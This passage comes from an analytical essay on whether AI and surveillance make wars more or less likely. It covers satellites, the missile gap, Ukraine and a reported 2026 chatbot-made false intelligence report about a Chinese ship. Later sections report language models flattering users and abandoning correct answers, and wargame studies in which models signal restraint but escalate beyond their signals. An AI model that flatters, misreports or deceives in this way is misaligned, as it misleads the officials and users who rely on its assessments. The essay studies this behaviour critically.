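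Officials may also react less calmly than the arithmetic implies. Just Security cites research in which national security experts were more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system than after a similar human error, such as accidentally shooting down an aircraft. They seemed to want to punish the rival for letting a machine make lethal decisions. Admitting that software was at fault might therefore make a crisis worse, even over a hotline set up for AI incidents.

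Before AI, governments already had trouble telling who had ordered a rival's attack. In October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether the Kremlin had meant to escalate. Moscow could at least ask its officers afterward why they had fired. Even the government that used a complex AI system may find it harder to learn why the system made a recommendation.

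### How far detection can catch up

Finders are also improving, and they can use several kinds of sensor. A decoy that looks right to a camera may give off the wrong heat or send no radio signals. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and each of four sensors independently exposes half of the decoys it examines. Only about 25 decoys would get past all four.

The sensors will also reject some real launchers, particularly if the hider has made them look fake. If each sensor wrongly rejects 5% of them, an attacker that trusts only what passes all four checks will miss about 19 launchers. That error is acceptable to a government that wants to know whether its rival has roughly 100 launchers or 200, but it would be disastrous for one that planned to destroy them all. Deception can therefore protect a nuclear force even when it fails to hide its size. This supports Geist's optimism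 about deterrence but limits the broader claim that rivals will become unreadable.

The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If all four feed the same software, a deception that exploits a flaw in that software might defeat all four at once. Geist and Blumenthal warned that programs that combine data from many sensors rely on approximations, which an enemy could exploit.

### When confusion restrains

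A government that distrusts its own information may hesitate to start a war. The CSIS wargame described earlier gives some evidence of how people behave when they are unsure. In the first round, players who knew nothing about their rival's AI chose mid-level moves, meant to test the rival's capabilities and resolve, 60% of the time, compared with 36% for the other players. They also put more effort into diplomacy and later retaliated more forcefully. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much nuclear risk they saw. The game was too small to show whether caution or harsher retaliation would prevail in a real crisis, but it suggests that uncertainty can encourage both.

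The earlier bargaining example helps explain when confusion is useful. State A had a tool that correctly identified B as weak or strong 80% of the time. Suppose B's deception makes the tool no better than a coin toss.

| Risk of war | Tool still works | A knows the tool is useless | A still thinks it is 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A starts 30% confident that B is weak** | 14% | 0% | 35% |
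| **A starts 50% confident that B is weak** | 10% | 50% | 25% |

Deception lowers the risk only if A was cautious to begin with and knows that its tool has failed. If A still trusts the tool, the risk more than doubles in both cases.

Officials may often fail to notice how little they know. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) assessed some 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident." Deceptions are also designed to go unnoticed, so a government that is fooled has little reason to become more careful.

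The danger of deception also depends on how it affects the rival's software. Hiding a submarine makes its owner more secure and may not make the other side any more afraid. Interfering with the AI that a rival uses to watch for an attack is far more dangerous, because the AI may fail in ways that nobody planned. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warned that such interference could set off a chain of failures and lead to accidental escalation. A government that only wanted to blind its rival might instead cause the rival's software to report an attack that isn't happening.

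## Has better surveillance reduced conflict before?

The arguments so far rest mostly on models and wargames, but surveillance has already improved greatly once before. Starting in 1960, satellites let the United States, and then the Soviet Union, photograph territory they had barely been able to see. If better information makes war less likely, we should see some evidence of it in the decades since.

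### Satellite owners and serious disputes

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) examined whether reconnaissance satellites reduced high-casualty militarized disputes between 1950 and 2010. In a militarized dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The study compared pairs of states, treating one as the potential aggressor and the other as the potential target. High-casualty disputes were significantly less likely when either state had reconnaissance satellites, and the effect was strongest when both did.

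In an article for the Lowy Institute, the two political scientists stressed that states with satellites were less likely to suffer a major attack. This held after they allowed for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Neither the study's abstract nor their articles for general readers give a figure for how much lower the risk was. "Significant" means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, and even a 10% reduction could be significant in a large enough data set.

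Their explanation starts from the fact that satellites keep working even when everyone knows they are there. Most other spying works only while it is secret, because a government that discovers a spy or a hacked network closes the leak. A government massing troops knows that others can see them by satellite, so a surprise attack looks less attractive. The potential target also has less reason to strike first out of fear. Better warning made a deal possible in the same way in the earlier bargaining example.

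This does not explain why serious disputes are also rarer when the potential aggressor has the satellites, since those satellites do not warn the target. Early and Gartzke accept that satellites can help an attacker, but they argue that when both sides know about this advantage, the weaker side usually makes concessions instead of fighting. If they are right, serious disputes are rarer partly because weaker states give way.

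The 1991 Gulf War fits poorly with the argument that better surveillance reduces conflict. According to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*, Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France then stopped selling them, which gave the United States a temporary monopoly, and American satellites revealed a great deal about Iraqi forces. Saddam Hussein knew that the Americans had satellites and still refused the concession that would have avoided the war.

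#### Power, numbers and dates

Countries that own satellites also tend to be countries that others would be reluctant to attack anyway. Early and Gartzke control for power in general, but the effect of nuclear weapons is harder to separate from that of satellites. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all had the bomb before they had reconnaissance satellites, and for decades few countries had one without the other. Britain had the bomb but relied on American satellites, while Japan launched its own in 2003 without having the bomb. With so few such cases, it is hard to tell whether fear of exposure or fear of nuclear retaliation deterred attacks. Bias could also run in the other direction, because countries with dangerous neighbors have the most reason to buy satellites. That would make the data understate any reduction in conflict from satellites.

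If satellites reduce conflict by making surprise harder to achieve, their effect should be much stronger after the end of 1976, when the United States first had a satellite that could send back good pictures almost at once. The first American spy satellites, code-named CORONA, dropped their film in capsules that aircraft caught in midair, so the pictures reached analysts days or weeks after they were taken.

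Far more countries own satellites now than in most of the period the study covers. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 38 countries with reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites in 2018. The number of these satellites owned by countries other than the United States had tripled in a decade. Countries without their own satellites have been able to buy detailed commercial images since about 2000. Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that a limited test suggested commercial imagery also reduces aggression, and they expect its spread to make major wars even rarer.

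Some recent wars do not fit the hope that better surveillance reduces conflict. India and Pakistan could both photograph each other's territory from space when they fought in 2025, and the United States, Israel and Iran all had satellites when their war began in 2026. But the number of pairs of countries that could fight grows quickly as more countries own satellites, from one pair with two owners to 703 with 38. A few more wars between owners would therefore not show that satellites had stopped reducing conflict. Testing that would require repeating the analysis with the years since 2010 included.

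### Measuring uncertainty itself

Owning a satellite is only an indirect sign of how much a government knows. Jeffrey Kaplow and Erik Gartzke tried to measure uncertainty more directly. Research institutes and government agencies publish estimates of each country's forces and revise them as better information arrives. Kaplow's *Research* page describes a working paper that treats large revisions as a sign that outsiders had been unsure, and tests whether uncertainty is associated with conflict. This project produced the preliminary evidence, mentioned earlier, that less uncertainty means less conflict.

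The measure makes a country that keeps its secrets perfectly look well understood, because nobody has a reason to revise their estimates of it. Public estimates may also differ from what a rival's intelligence service knows. In a related 2021 article, Kaplow and Gartzke asked why some countries are harder to assess than others, and looked for answers in both the countries themselves and their strategic environment.

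Another test had the opposite result. The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub found that conflict was less likely to begin when it was more uncertain who would win, according to Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017). When measuring uncertainty, they took into account the major powers, neighbors and other states in the region that might join in.

In *Are You Certain?*, Schub studied what individual officials said in more than 850 texts from declassified documents on 44 Cold War crises involving the United States. Greater certainty could make war more likely when officials were surer than their evidence justified. This happened most often when leaders had no combat experience or left their diplomats out of the assessment.

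The results are compatible because each test measured a different kind of uncertainty. A government may hesitate because it does not know who would join a war, or blunder because it misjudges a rival's army. So learning how many tanks a rival has need not have the same effect as learning who would join a war.

### The missile gap

The records of the "missile gap" come close to showing how new information changed a particular decision, which statistics cannot do. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Over the next four years American intelligence tried to work out how many ICBMs the Soviets had or would soon have. The main estimates appear in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) and in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection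 of CIA studies.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers | Expected by |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | Mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 (Air Force: at least 120) | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Already in place |

Even the last figure was somewhat high. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) reports that American intelligence had found just six ICBMs in the Soviet Union by 1962.

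The uncertainty was mainly about capabilities. The estimate that replaced those of 1957, now in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, assumed that Moscow did not intend to start a general war. Analysts had detected nearly every successful Soviet test flight, so they knew roughly what the missile could do. But they had almost no evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were building or where they were putting them.

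Analysts filled the gap with assumptions. They reasoned that a country with a working ICBM and so much to gain from it would build a lot of them, and in 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that mass production had begun. But the first model was clumsy and could not hold its fuel for long, so the Soviets deployed only a handful while they developed a better one. British analysts worked from much the same evidence with different assumptions and came closer to the truth about ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. In Washington, the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

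#### Proving that something is not there

In August 1960 the first successful CORONA mission returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. Muszyński-Sulima credits it with bringing the estimate down to 10–25 within a month, but the CIA's history dates that estimate to September 1961, more than a year after the mission.

The first film contained no direct evidence of missile deployment, but analysts had already decided that finding none would not prove there were no missiles. If the Soviets had scattered ten missile complexes at random and the satellites had clear pictures of half the suitable land, the chance of missing all ten would have been about one in a thousand. But an analyst who thought the Soviets had chosen places that were hard to photograph could reject that calculation. The June 1961 estimate left open whether the missiles were well hidden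 or there weren't many.

Later flights covered most of the remaining places. Suspected sites turned out to be something else or were barely under construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. Early that September a panel of outside experts concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 launch pads in operation.

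Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts took a similar lack of evidence as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. The analysts of 1961 had the advantage of looking for something too large to hide easily, and a human source who knew nothing of the photographs gave them a matching account. Even so, the Air Force dissented and predicted a much faster Soviet build-up.

#### Did the correction slow American arming?

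Muszyński-Sulima argues that better surveillance reduced conflict during the Cold War. Once Congress could see that the Soviet Union was behind, it accepted lower spending, and the defense budget fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 until the Vietnam War escalated in 1965. Some American officials had considered attacking the Soviet Union before it became too strong. Reliable information allowed them to depend on deterrence instead.

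The decisions about missiles suggest the opposite. The National Security Archive's *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* (1961) is a Pentagon plan dated September 23, two days after the corrected estimate. In the accompanying *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, Robert McNamara recommended buying 150 more Minuteman ICBMs and six more Polaris missile submarines. Officials must have prepared much of the plan before the new estimate, but they did not reverse it afterward. When the Pentagon publicly described America's superiority that autumn, Kennedy promised to do whatever was necessary "to protect our lead," according to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*.

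By the time Lyndon Johnson was president, the government had approved 950 Minuteman missiles. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*, Gordon pointed out that, by McNamara's own analysis, the United States could meet its goal of "assured destruction" of the Soviet Union under expected conditions without any Minutemen. The force still grew to 1,000.

Muszyński-Sulima points out that the number of American bombers fell from 1,100 to 800 between 1964 and 1965. In the same figures, the number of ICBMs rose from 860 to 935, so the United States was partly replacing old weapons with new ones. The corrected estimate of Soviet ICBMs may still have held the total down. The head of the US bomber and missile force wanted 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and McNamara would have found it harder to refuse if the Soviets had had hundreds of ICBMs.

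Exposing the bluff may also have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis. Many historians think Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. During the crisis, however, satellites helped Kennedy judge that Moscow was not getting ready for a wider war, because CORONA pictures of Eastern Europe showed only modest military preparations.

American surveillance did not restrain the Soviet buildup for long. In 1964 the CIA thought Moscow had given up on matching the American arsenal, apparently because Soviet leaders knew Washington would notice and respond. But by 1972 the Soviets had built about 1,600 ICBMs in view of American satellites, compared with America's 1,054. Surveillance had corrected a false alarm, but both governments had other reasons to arm.

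### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in late 2021, and anyone with an internet connection could see them in commercial satellite images. In January 2022 Early and Gartzke applied their theory to the crisis in Good Authority. They wrote that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine, and that the size of the invasion it would need might make Vladimir Putin hesitate. Russia invaded on February 24, even though the American and British governments had published intelligence that in several cases predicted how, when and where it would attack.

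Early and Gartzke answered in 360info that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as security cameras do not stop every crime. This is reasonable for a single case, since someone who was 70% confident that satellites halve the risk of attack should still be 54% confident after one invasion. But the same reply could explain away any number of invasions unless the theory also specifies how often deterrence should fail. Ukraine is also an imperfect test because it had no working reconnaissance satellite of its own until that January and relied on commercial images and foreign governments.

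#### Troops in view, intentions in doubt

Nobody disputed that the troops were there, but it was unclear what Putin meant to do with them. Early and Gartzke had acknowledged that satellites are better at showing "what" than "why." Russia made little effort to hide the possibility of an invasion and used it to press demands on NATO, which led many observers to suspect a bluff.

A convincing bluff also needs troops, so photographs of them could not show whether Russia intended to invade. Suppose an allied government thinks there is a 30% chance that it does. If an invader would certainly mass its forces and a bluffer would do so nine times in ten, seeing the troops raises the estimate only to 32%. If the government then sees Russia move blood supplies to the border, which an invader would certainly do but a bluffer would do only one time in five, the estimate rises to 70%. But a bluffer who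 knows that others are watching has a reason to move blood supplies too.

Several European governments doubted the American warnings, and the Ukrainian government played them down in public. Some allies were reluctant to take American intelligence on trust because they remembered Iraq. Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterward that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would do Russia too much damage. The French were right about the damage, but they wrongly assumed that Putin expected it too.

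Russian leaders badly misjudged how hard Ukraine would fight. Their satellites could photograph Ukrainian bases but couldn't show how soldiers and civilians would respond to an invasion. Within weeks, long columns of Russian vehicles had stalled on the roads to Kyiv, and Russia withdrew from the north.

In Fearon's account of war, an attacker that overrates its chances may reject a deal it should have taken. In early 2022, the belief that most needed correcting was therefore Putin's view of his chances in Ukraine. Moscow learned from the American disclosures that others knew its plan and would impose sanctions, but not that the plan would fail, because Washington had overrated Russia too. Even if American officials had predicted failure, Putin would have had good reason to dismiss a warning from a government that wanted to stop him.

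The intelligence had clearer effects once the fighting began. Early and Gartzke describe how American satellite images helped Ukrainian units find and ambush Russian armor. Some observers also credit public images of the build-up with making the international response faster and larger.

### How far AI resembles a satellite

Software that searches photographs for missile launchers continues the work that CORONA began. It might have shortened the year between the first film and the corrected estimate, because much of that time went into photographing and examining suspected sites. A skeptical analyst can check the software's findings against the same photograph, and so can outsiders. Lin-Greenberg's *Private Eyes in the Sky* reports survey experiments in which commercial satellite images shifted public opinion and could strengthen or weaken the effect of a government's statements.

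An AI system that estimates whether a rival intends to attack is more like the American estimate of December 1957. It has to fill gaps in thin evidence with assumptions, and no photograph can show whether its estimate is right. A government would also struggle to convince others to believe the estimate. In 2022 the allies could examine the pictures of Russian troops but had to trust much of what Washington said about Putin's plans. They would find a probability produced by secret software even harder to accept, particularly if another country's software gave a different one.

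Early and Gartzke also argue that open advantages usually lead to bargaining, but that a government with a secret advantage is tempted to save it for an attack, because the rival would fix the weakness as soon as it learned of it. This is a reason to worry about secret AI, since a government whose system found a gap in a rival's air defenses would face the same temptation. Satellites created little of this temptation because they kept working after everyone knew about them.

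Reconnaissance satellites also came to serve both sides. Moscow protested against American satellites until it had its own, and in 1972 the two governments agreed not to interfere with the satellites they used to check each other's compliance with arms limits. A government that uses AI to gain an advantage over a rival has little reason to share what it learns. The closest equivalent to CORONA's open successors would be AI whose findings a rival could verify, such as a count of launchers published with the photographs used to make it.

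## Does AI correct or confirm what officials already believe?

The CORONA photographs lowered the American estimate of Soviet missiles partly because analysts could return to the film and check each suspected site. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report whose central claim came from a chatbot. Officials did not look closely at the source of the claim until shortly before the operation was due to begin.

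### From a question about cargo to aircraft in the air

CNN first reported the episode on September 18, months after it happened, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii-based command where some of the intelligence originated responded to CNN's questions. The sequence of events below could therefore be incomplete, though no official has publicly offered a different one.

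An analyst in US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence that Special Operations Command Pacific had produced on the ship's cargo manifest. According to the news agency Report (2026), the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. CNN could not find out what the cargo was, so we cannot tell whether the chatbot confused two similar items or produced the answer from almost nothing.

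The analyst then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the claim look like conventional intelligence. The report circulated within the military, and commanders began planning to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that military planes were already in the air. Officials then examined the report more closely, learned how the analyst had produced it, and called off the operation.

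One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war." The source may have seen the report, but the claim about war is a guess about what China would have done. A precedent suggests a less dramatic outcome, though still a damaging one. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none. Washington refused to apologize, but the dispute did not lead to war. The case also shows that intelligence services can make this mistake without AI. But in 1993 the two governments had weeks to arrange a search that both could accept, whereas the 2026 operation would have put armed Americans on a Chinese ship in the middle of a war.

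### What suspicion may have contributed

A ship from a rival country was sailing near a country at war with the United States, partly over its nuclear program. An official with an enemy image of China would easily believe a story about nuclear components. American officials were suspicious of Chinese shipping. In September 2026 two of them accused the state-owned shipping company COSCO of using hidden equipment to spy on military communications, according to The Straits Times' *COSCO’s global fleet doubles as Beijing spy network, US says*. China's embassy called the accusation baseless. Nothing published connects that suspicion to the earlier incident or identifies the ship as COSCO's.

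The effect could have been large. Suppose a chatbot flags 90% of the ships that carry nuclear components and 5% of those that don't. If it flags a ship, an officer who thinks one in a hundred ships on this route carries them should put the chance that this one does at about 15%. Given the same warning, an officer who thinks one in five carries them should put it at about 82%.

The second use of AI could have done as much damage as the first. Suppose the less suspicious officer also assumes that a human analyst has checked the claim, and that such checks catch nine errors in ten. The officer's estimate of the chance then rises from 15% to about 65%. If nobody checked the claim, the estimate should have stayed at 15%.

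The facts published so far don't show whether anything like this happened. Nobody has published the analyst's question, and "What is this ship carrying?" could produce a different answer than "Could this be nuclear equipment?" TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nothing is known about what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst realized that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. The officials who stopped the operation presumably held much the same view of China as everyone else, and they still checked, so suspicion may have delayed the correction but did not prevent it.

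CNN's sources put more weight on time pressure and uncritical trust in the tools. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, some officials said AI had put pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster, and several said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. One source said such errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* notes that the complaint about pressure came partly from older officials who broadly support military AI, which makes it harder to dismiss as nostalgia.

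An expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) went further and said that AI multiplies errors "by orders of magnitude," while granting that the 2003 invasion of Iraq rested on flawed intelligence produced without AI. No published figures support a multiplier that large. AI could still increase errors by a smaller factor, even if it made them less often than people do. If AI halved the share of reports with a serious error from 2% to 1%, but analysts wrote 5,000 reports instead of 1,000, the number with serious errors would rise from 20 to 50.

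### Who trusts the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checks that a person's would get. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested which prevails in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile. After answering, participants could receive a suggestion, described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers measured how often they switched.

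The results depended on how much people knew about AI. People who knew the least were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate their own competence. The results also depended on how hard the task was and whether the experimenters described the adviser as highly competent or well tested.

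The younger analysts CNN's sources complained about could belong to the middle group, since they use chatbots constantly and may know little about how the tools fail. The effect of labels also fits the ship incident, where a standard format had the same effect as the label "well tested" in the experiment.

The participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft. Officers have more training and more at stake, and they may be more skeptical. Lushenko (2023), in *AI and the future of warfare*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that many supported adopting AI-enabled weapons that they did not fully trust. But the survey measured attitudes, which are a poor guide to how officers treat a plausible report on duty. There is still very little experimental evidence on officers or analysts making real intelligence judgments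 with modern chatbots.

Some evidence on this question comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the system's software.

In a contrasting case from 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members who expected an attack told the captain it was descending toward them. The Navy's investigators concluded that people under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the scenario they had in mind.

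A crew can accept a bad machine reading or override a good one. Expecting an enemy makes both errors more likely if the crew believes the machine more often when it reports a threat. Experiments have neglected this possibility. Horowitz and Kahn measured whether people deferred to AI in general, but for rivals it matters more whether officials defer equally to reassuring and alarming answers. If they accept "hostile" from the software but double-check "friendly," even an unbiased system will push them toward the enemy image.

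### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz expects a cycle that begins with overconfidence soon after armed forces adopt a system. The system then fails, perhaps publicly, and people overcorrect, ignoring a tool that would have helped. With experience and training, their trust eventually comes to match how well the system performs, which he calls calibration.

This is plausible for jobs with plenty of feedback. A unit that uses software to recognize tanks will learn within weeks how often it is wrong. But the last stage may never arrive for warnings of war. To show with 95% confidence that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time, its users need to check about 300 cases in a row and find no errors. Serious crises with one rival are far too rare for that. The Pentagon's 30-day target for adopting new commercial models would also restart the cycle for users several times a year.

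The ship incident should have moved some American officials from the first stage to the second, but there are few signs that it slowed adoption. TechRadar reports that, according to the Defense Department, more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its in-house platform for commercial models, within five months, though most of them were probably not using it to write intelligence reports.

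Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false warning of 1983, is the usual example of someone who got the balance right. The satellites had reported one American missile launch and then four more. Investigators later found that sunlight reflected from clouds had registered as the flare of rocket engines.

Petrov doubted the alarm because the system was new, he had little confidence in it, and ground-based radar showed nothing. Above all, he believed that if the United States attacked, it would launch hundreds of missiles, not five. If an alarm showing five missiles was no more likely in a real attack than in a malfunction, it was not evidence of an attack.

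Petrov overruled the machine because he already had a theory of how an enemy would behave, and he rejected data that did not fit it. Analysts did the same thing before the invasion of Iraq, when they explained away inspections that found nothing. But Petrov's theory gave him a specific prediction that the alarm contradicted, whereas the analysts' theory could fit any evidence. Petrov is remembered because he was right, though he said afterward that he had not been certain.

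An officer in Petrov's position today would find it harder to judge a warning from a chatbot. Petrov could compare the five missiles on his screen with what he expected an attack to look like. A language model would also supply reasons to believe the warning. It might output an explanation that a small opening salvo was meant to blind the country's radars, which could sound convincing whether or not it was true.

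### Answers that agree with the question

Chatbots also tend to agree with the person using them, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, in which developers ask people to rate a model's answers and then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters liked. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that raters often preferred answers that matched their own views, even over correct answers that didn't. All five assistants they tested were sycophantic, and sometimes abandoned a correct answer when a user questioned it.

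Developers have worked on the problem since, with mixed results. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users too much. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested eleven models on questions about personal conflicts and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. Users rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more. This makes it less likely that customers will demand blunter models, although an intelligence agency could insist on one.

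Sycophancy makes a model's agreement less informative to an analyst. Suppose an analyst is 60% sure that a rival is preparing an attack and asks a model for an assessment. If the model were right 80% of the time whatever the analyst thought, its agreement would justify raising that estimate to 86%. But if it agreed 90% of the time when the analyst was right and 70% of the time when the analyst was wrong, its agreement would justify only 66%. An analyst who doesn't know the model is sycophantic will still raise the estimate to 86% and report it with "high confidence".

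An analyst can easily test for this by opening two conversations, asking in one for signs of an attack and in the other for signs of an exercise, and seeing whether the model confirms both interpretations. Nothing in CNN's account suggests that the analyst in the ship case did this or was told to.

AI sycophancy would do the most harm in a government where people already tell the leader what the leader wants to hear. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (2025) argues that Chinese subordinates filter intelligence to fit their leaders' expectations and that relying heavily on AI makes this worse, much as distorted reporting contributed to Russia's miscalculation in Ukraine. The KGB's stations had the same incentives during Operation RYAN, when no chatbots were involved.

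Unlike a nervous subordinate, though, a model has no career to protect. A leader who asked it directly and in neutral terms might get an answer that no colonel would dare to give. But engineers would have to be willing to build a system that contradicts the leader, which they may hesitate to do because they have their own careers to consider.

### One model, many reports

Intelligence agencies have long been wary of treating one source as several. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. The US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated nearly 100 reports based on what he said, and someone reading several of them could easily forget that they all came from one man.

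A language model used by several agencies could have the same effect without anyone noticing. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is about to attack, and then three agencies, each right 80% of the time, all report that an attack is coming.

| How the agencies reached their conclusions | Chance of an attack after three reports |
|---|---|
| Independently, from separate evidence | 88% |
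| By putting the same evidence through the same model | 31% |

The two extra reports in the second row add nothing. To tell which row applies, the official needs to know what software each agency used and what went into it, and an ordinary intelligence report may not include that.

American tools may be more alike than their names suggest. *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (Israel National News) quotes a former senior official who told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick." Buying from different companies would help less than expected, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same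 wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

After the ship incident, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and safety practices, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A shared standard would clearly help, but if every agency used the same tool, they would all make the same mistakes at the same time. Agencies should probably follow the same rules and use different software, though a government buying in a hurry could easily end up with the same software and different rules.

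Two rivals' AI models could also share a bias. In *Artificial Eyes*, the company Recorded Future judged that the Chinese military has very likely adapted both foreign and domestic models for intelligence work. It inferred this from patents, procurement records and military articles. If it is right, analysts in Washington and Beijing might sometimes be asking related models about each other. If those models tended to interpret ambiguous movements as threatening, both governments would be alarmed at once, and each would see the other's reaction as confirmation.

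### Language models in simulated crises

Besides having models report on a rival, researchers have asked them what to do about one. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues found that five older models tended to escalate simulated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Later work has used newer models and larger sets of questions.

The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. It varied the country names to see whether the advice changed, and the models often recommended more escalation and intervention to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta gave more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

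This kind of bias could come from the training texts rather than from hostility to anyone. Those texts describe a great many American interventions, so a model may have learned that Washington tends to intervene. It would then advise a president to follow that pattern, which would confirm what officials already believe. All seven models are now out of date, and their successors may not lean the same way. An agency can still use the same method, swapping the country names in its own prompts and checking whether the answer changes.

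Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, studied how language models judge an opponent over the course of a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed both sides, predicted the rival's move, and then chose a public signal and an action. The signal did not have to match the action, so a model could promise restraint and still attack.

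The models put a lot of effort into judging each other's intentions, tracking whether a rival's actions had matched its signals to decide how far to believe it. This didn't make the games safer. Threats more often produced counter-escalation than retreat, and when both sides found each other credible, the conflict sped up. Claude usually did what it had signaled while the stakes were low but went beyond its signals as they rose, so its earlier consistency became misleading. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline, and lost them. When it faced a deadline, it turned aggressive near the end, and opponents that had learned to expect restraint did not predict this. Rosato had warned that past conduct is a guide only while circumstances stay the same, and the deadline changed GPT-5.2's circumstances.

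Payne also included accidents, which made a move more escalatory than the one the model had chosen. They occurred in 86% of the games, and the rival saw only the resulting move, not the model's original choice.

Euronews' *AI on the battlefield* (2026) reported that chatbots in the King's College study almost always chose to threaten nuclear use. In 95% of the games, at least one side went further and used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon. Full-scale nuclear attacks on the other country were rare. The models had eight options for giving ground, from a small concession to surrender, and never used any of them. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

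These numbers are weaker evidence about real crises than the headlines implied. The game clearly defined winning and losing and offered an escalation ladder that included nuclear weapons, so a model trained on a lot of strategic theory would have recognized the kind of game and played to win. It had no cities to lose and no generals or allies to object. No human players went through the same scenarios under the same rules, so it is unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash were also not their makers' strongest models at the time.

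The setup affects the outcome, since Keay's simulated wars, described earlier, mostly ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Payne doubts that any government is about to give a chatbot control of its nuclear arsenal, and presents the games as a way to study how models reason.

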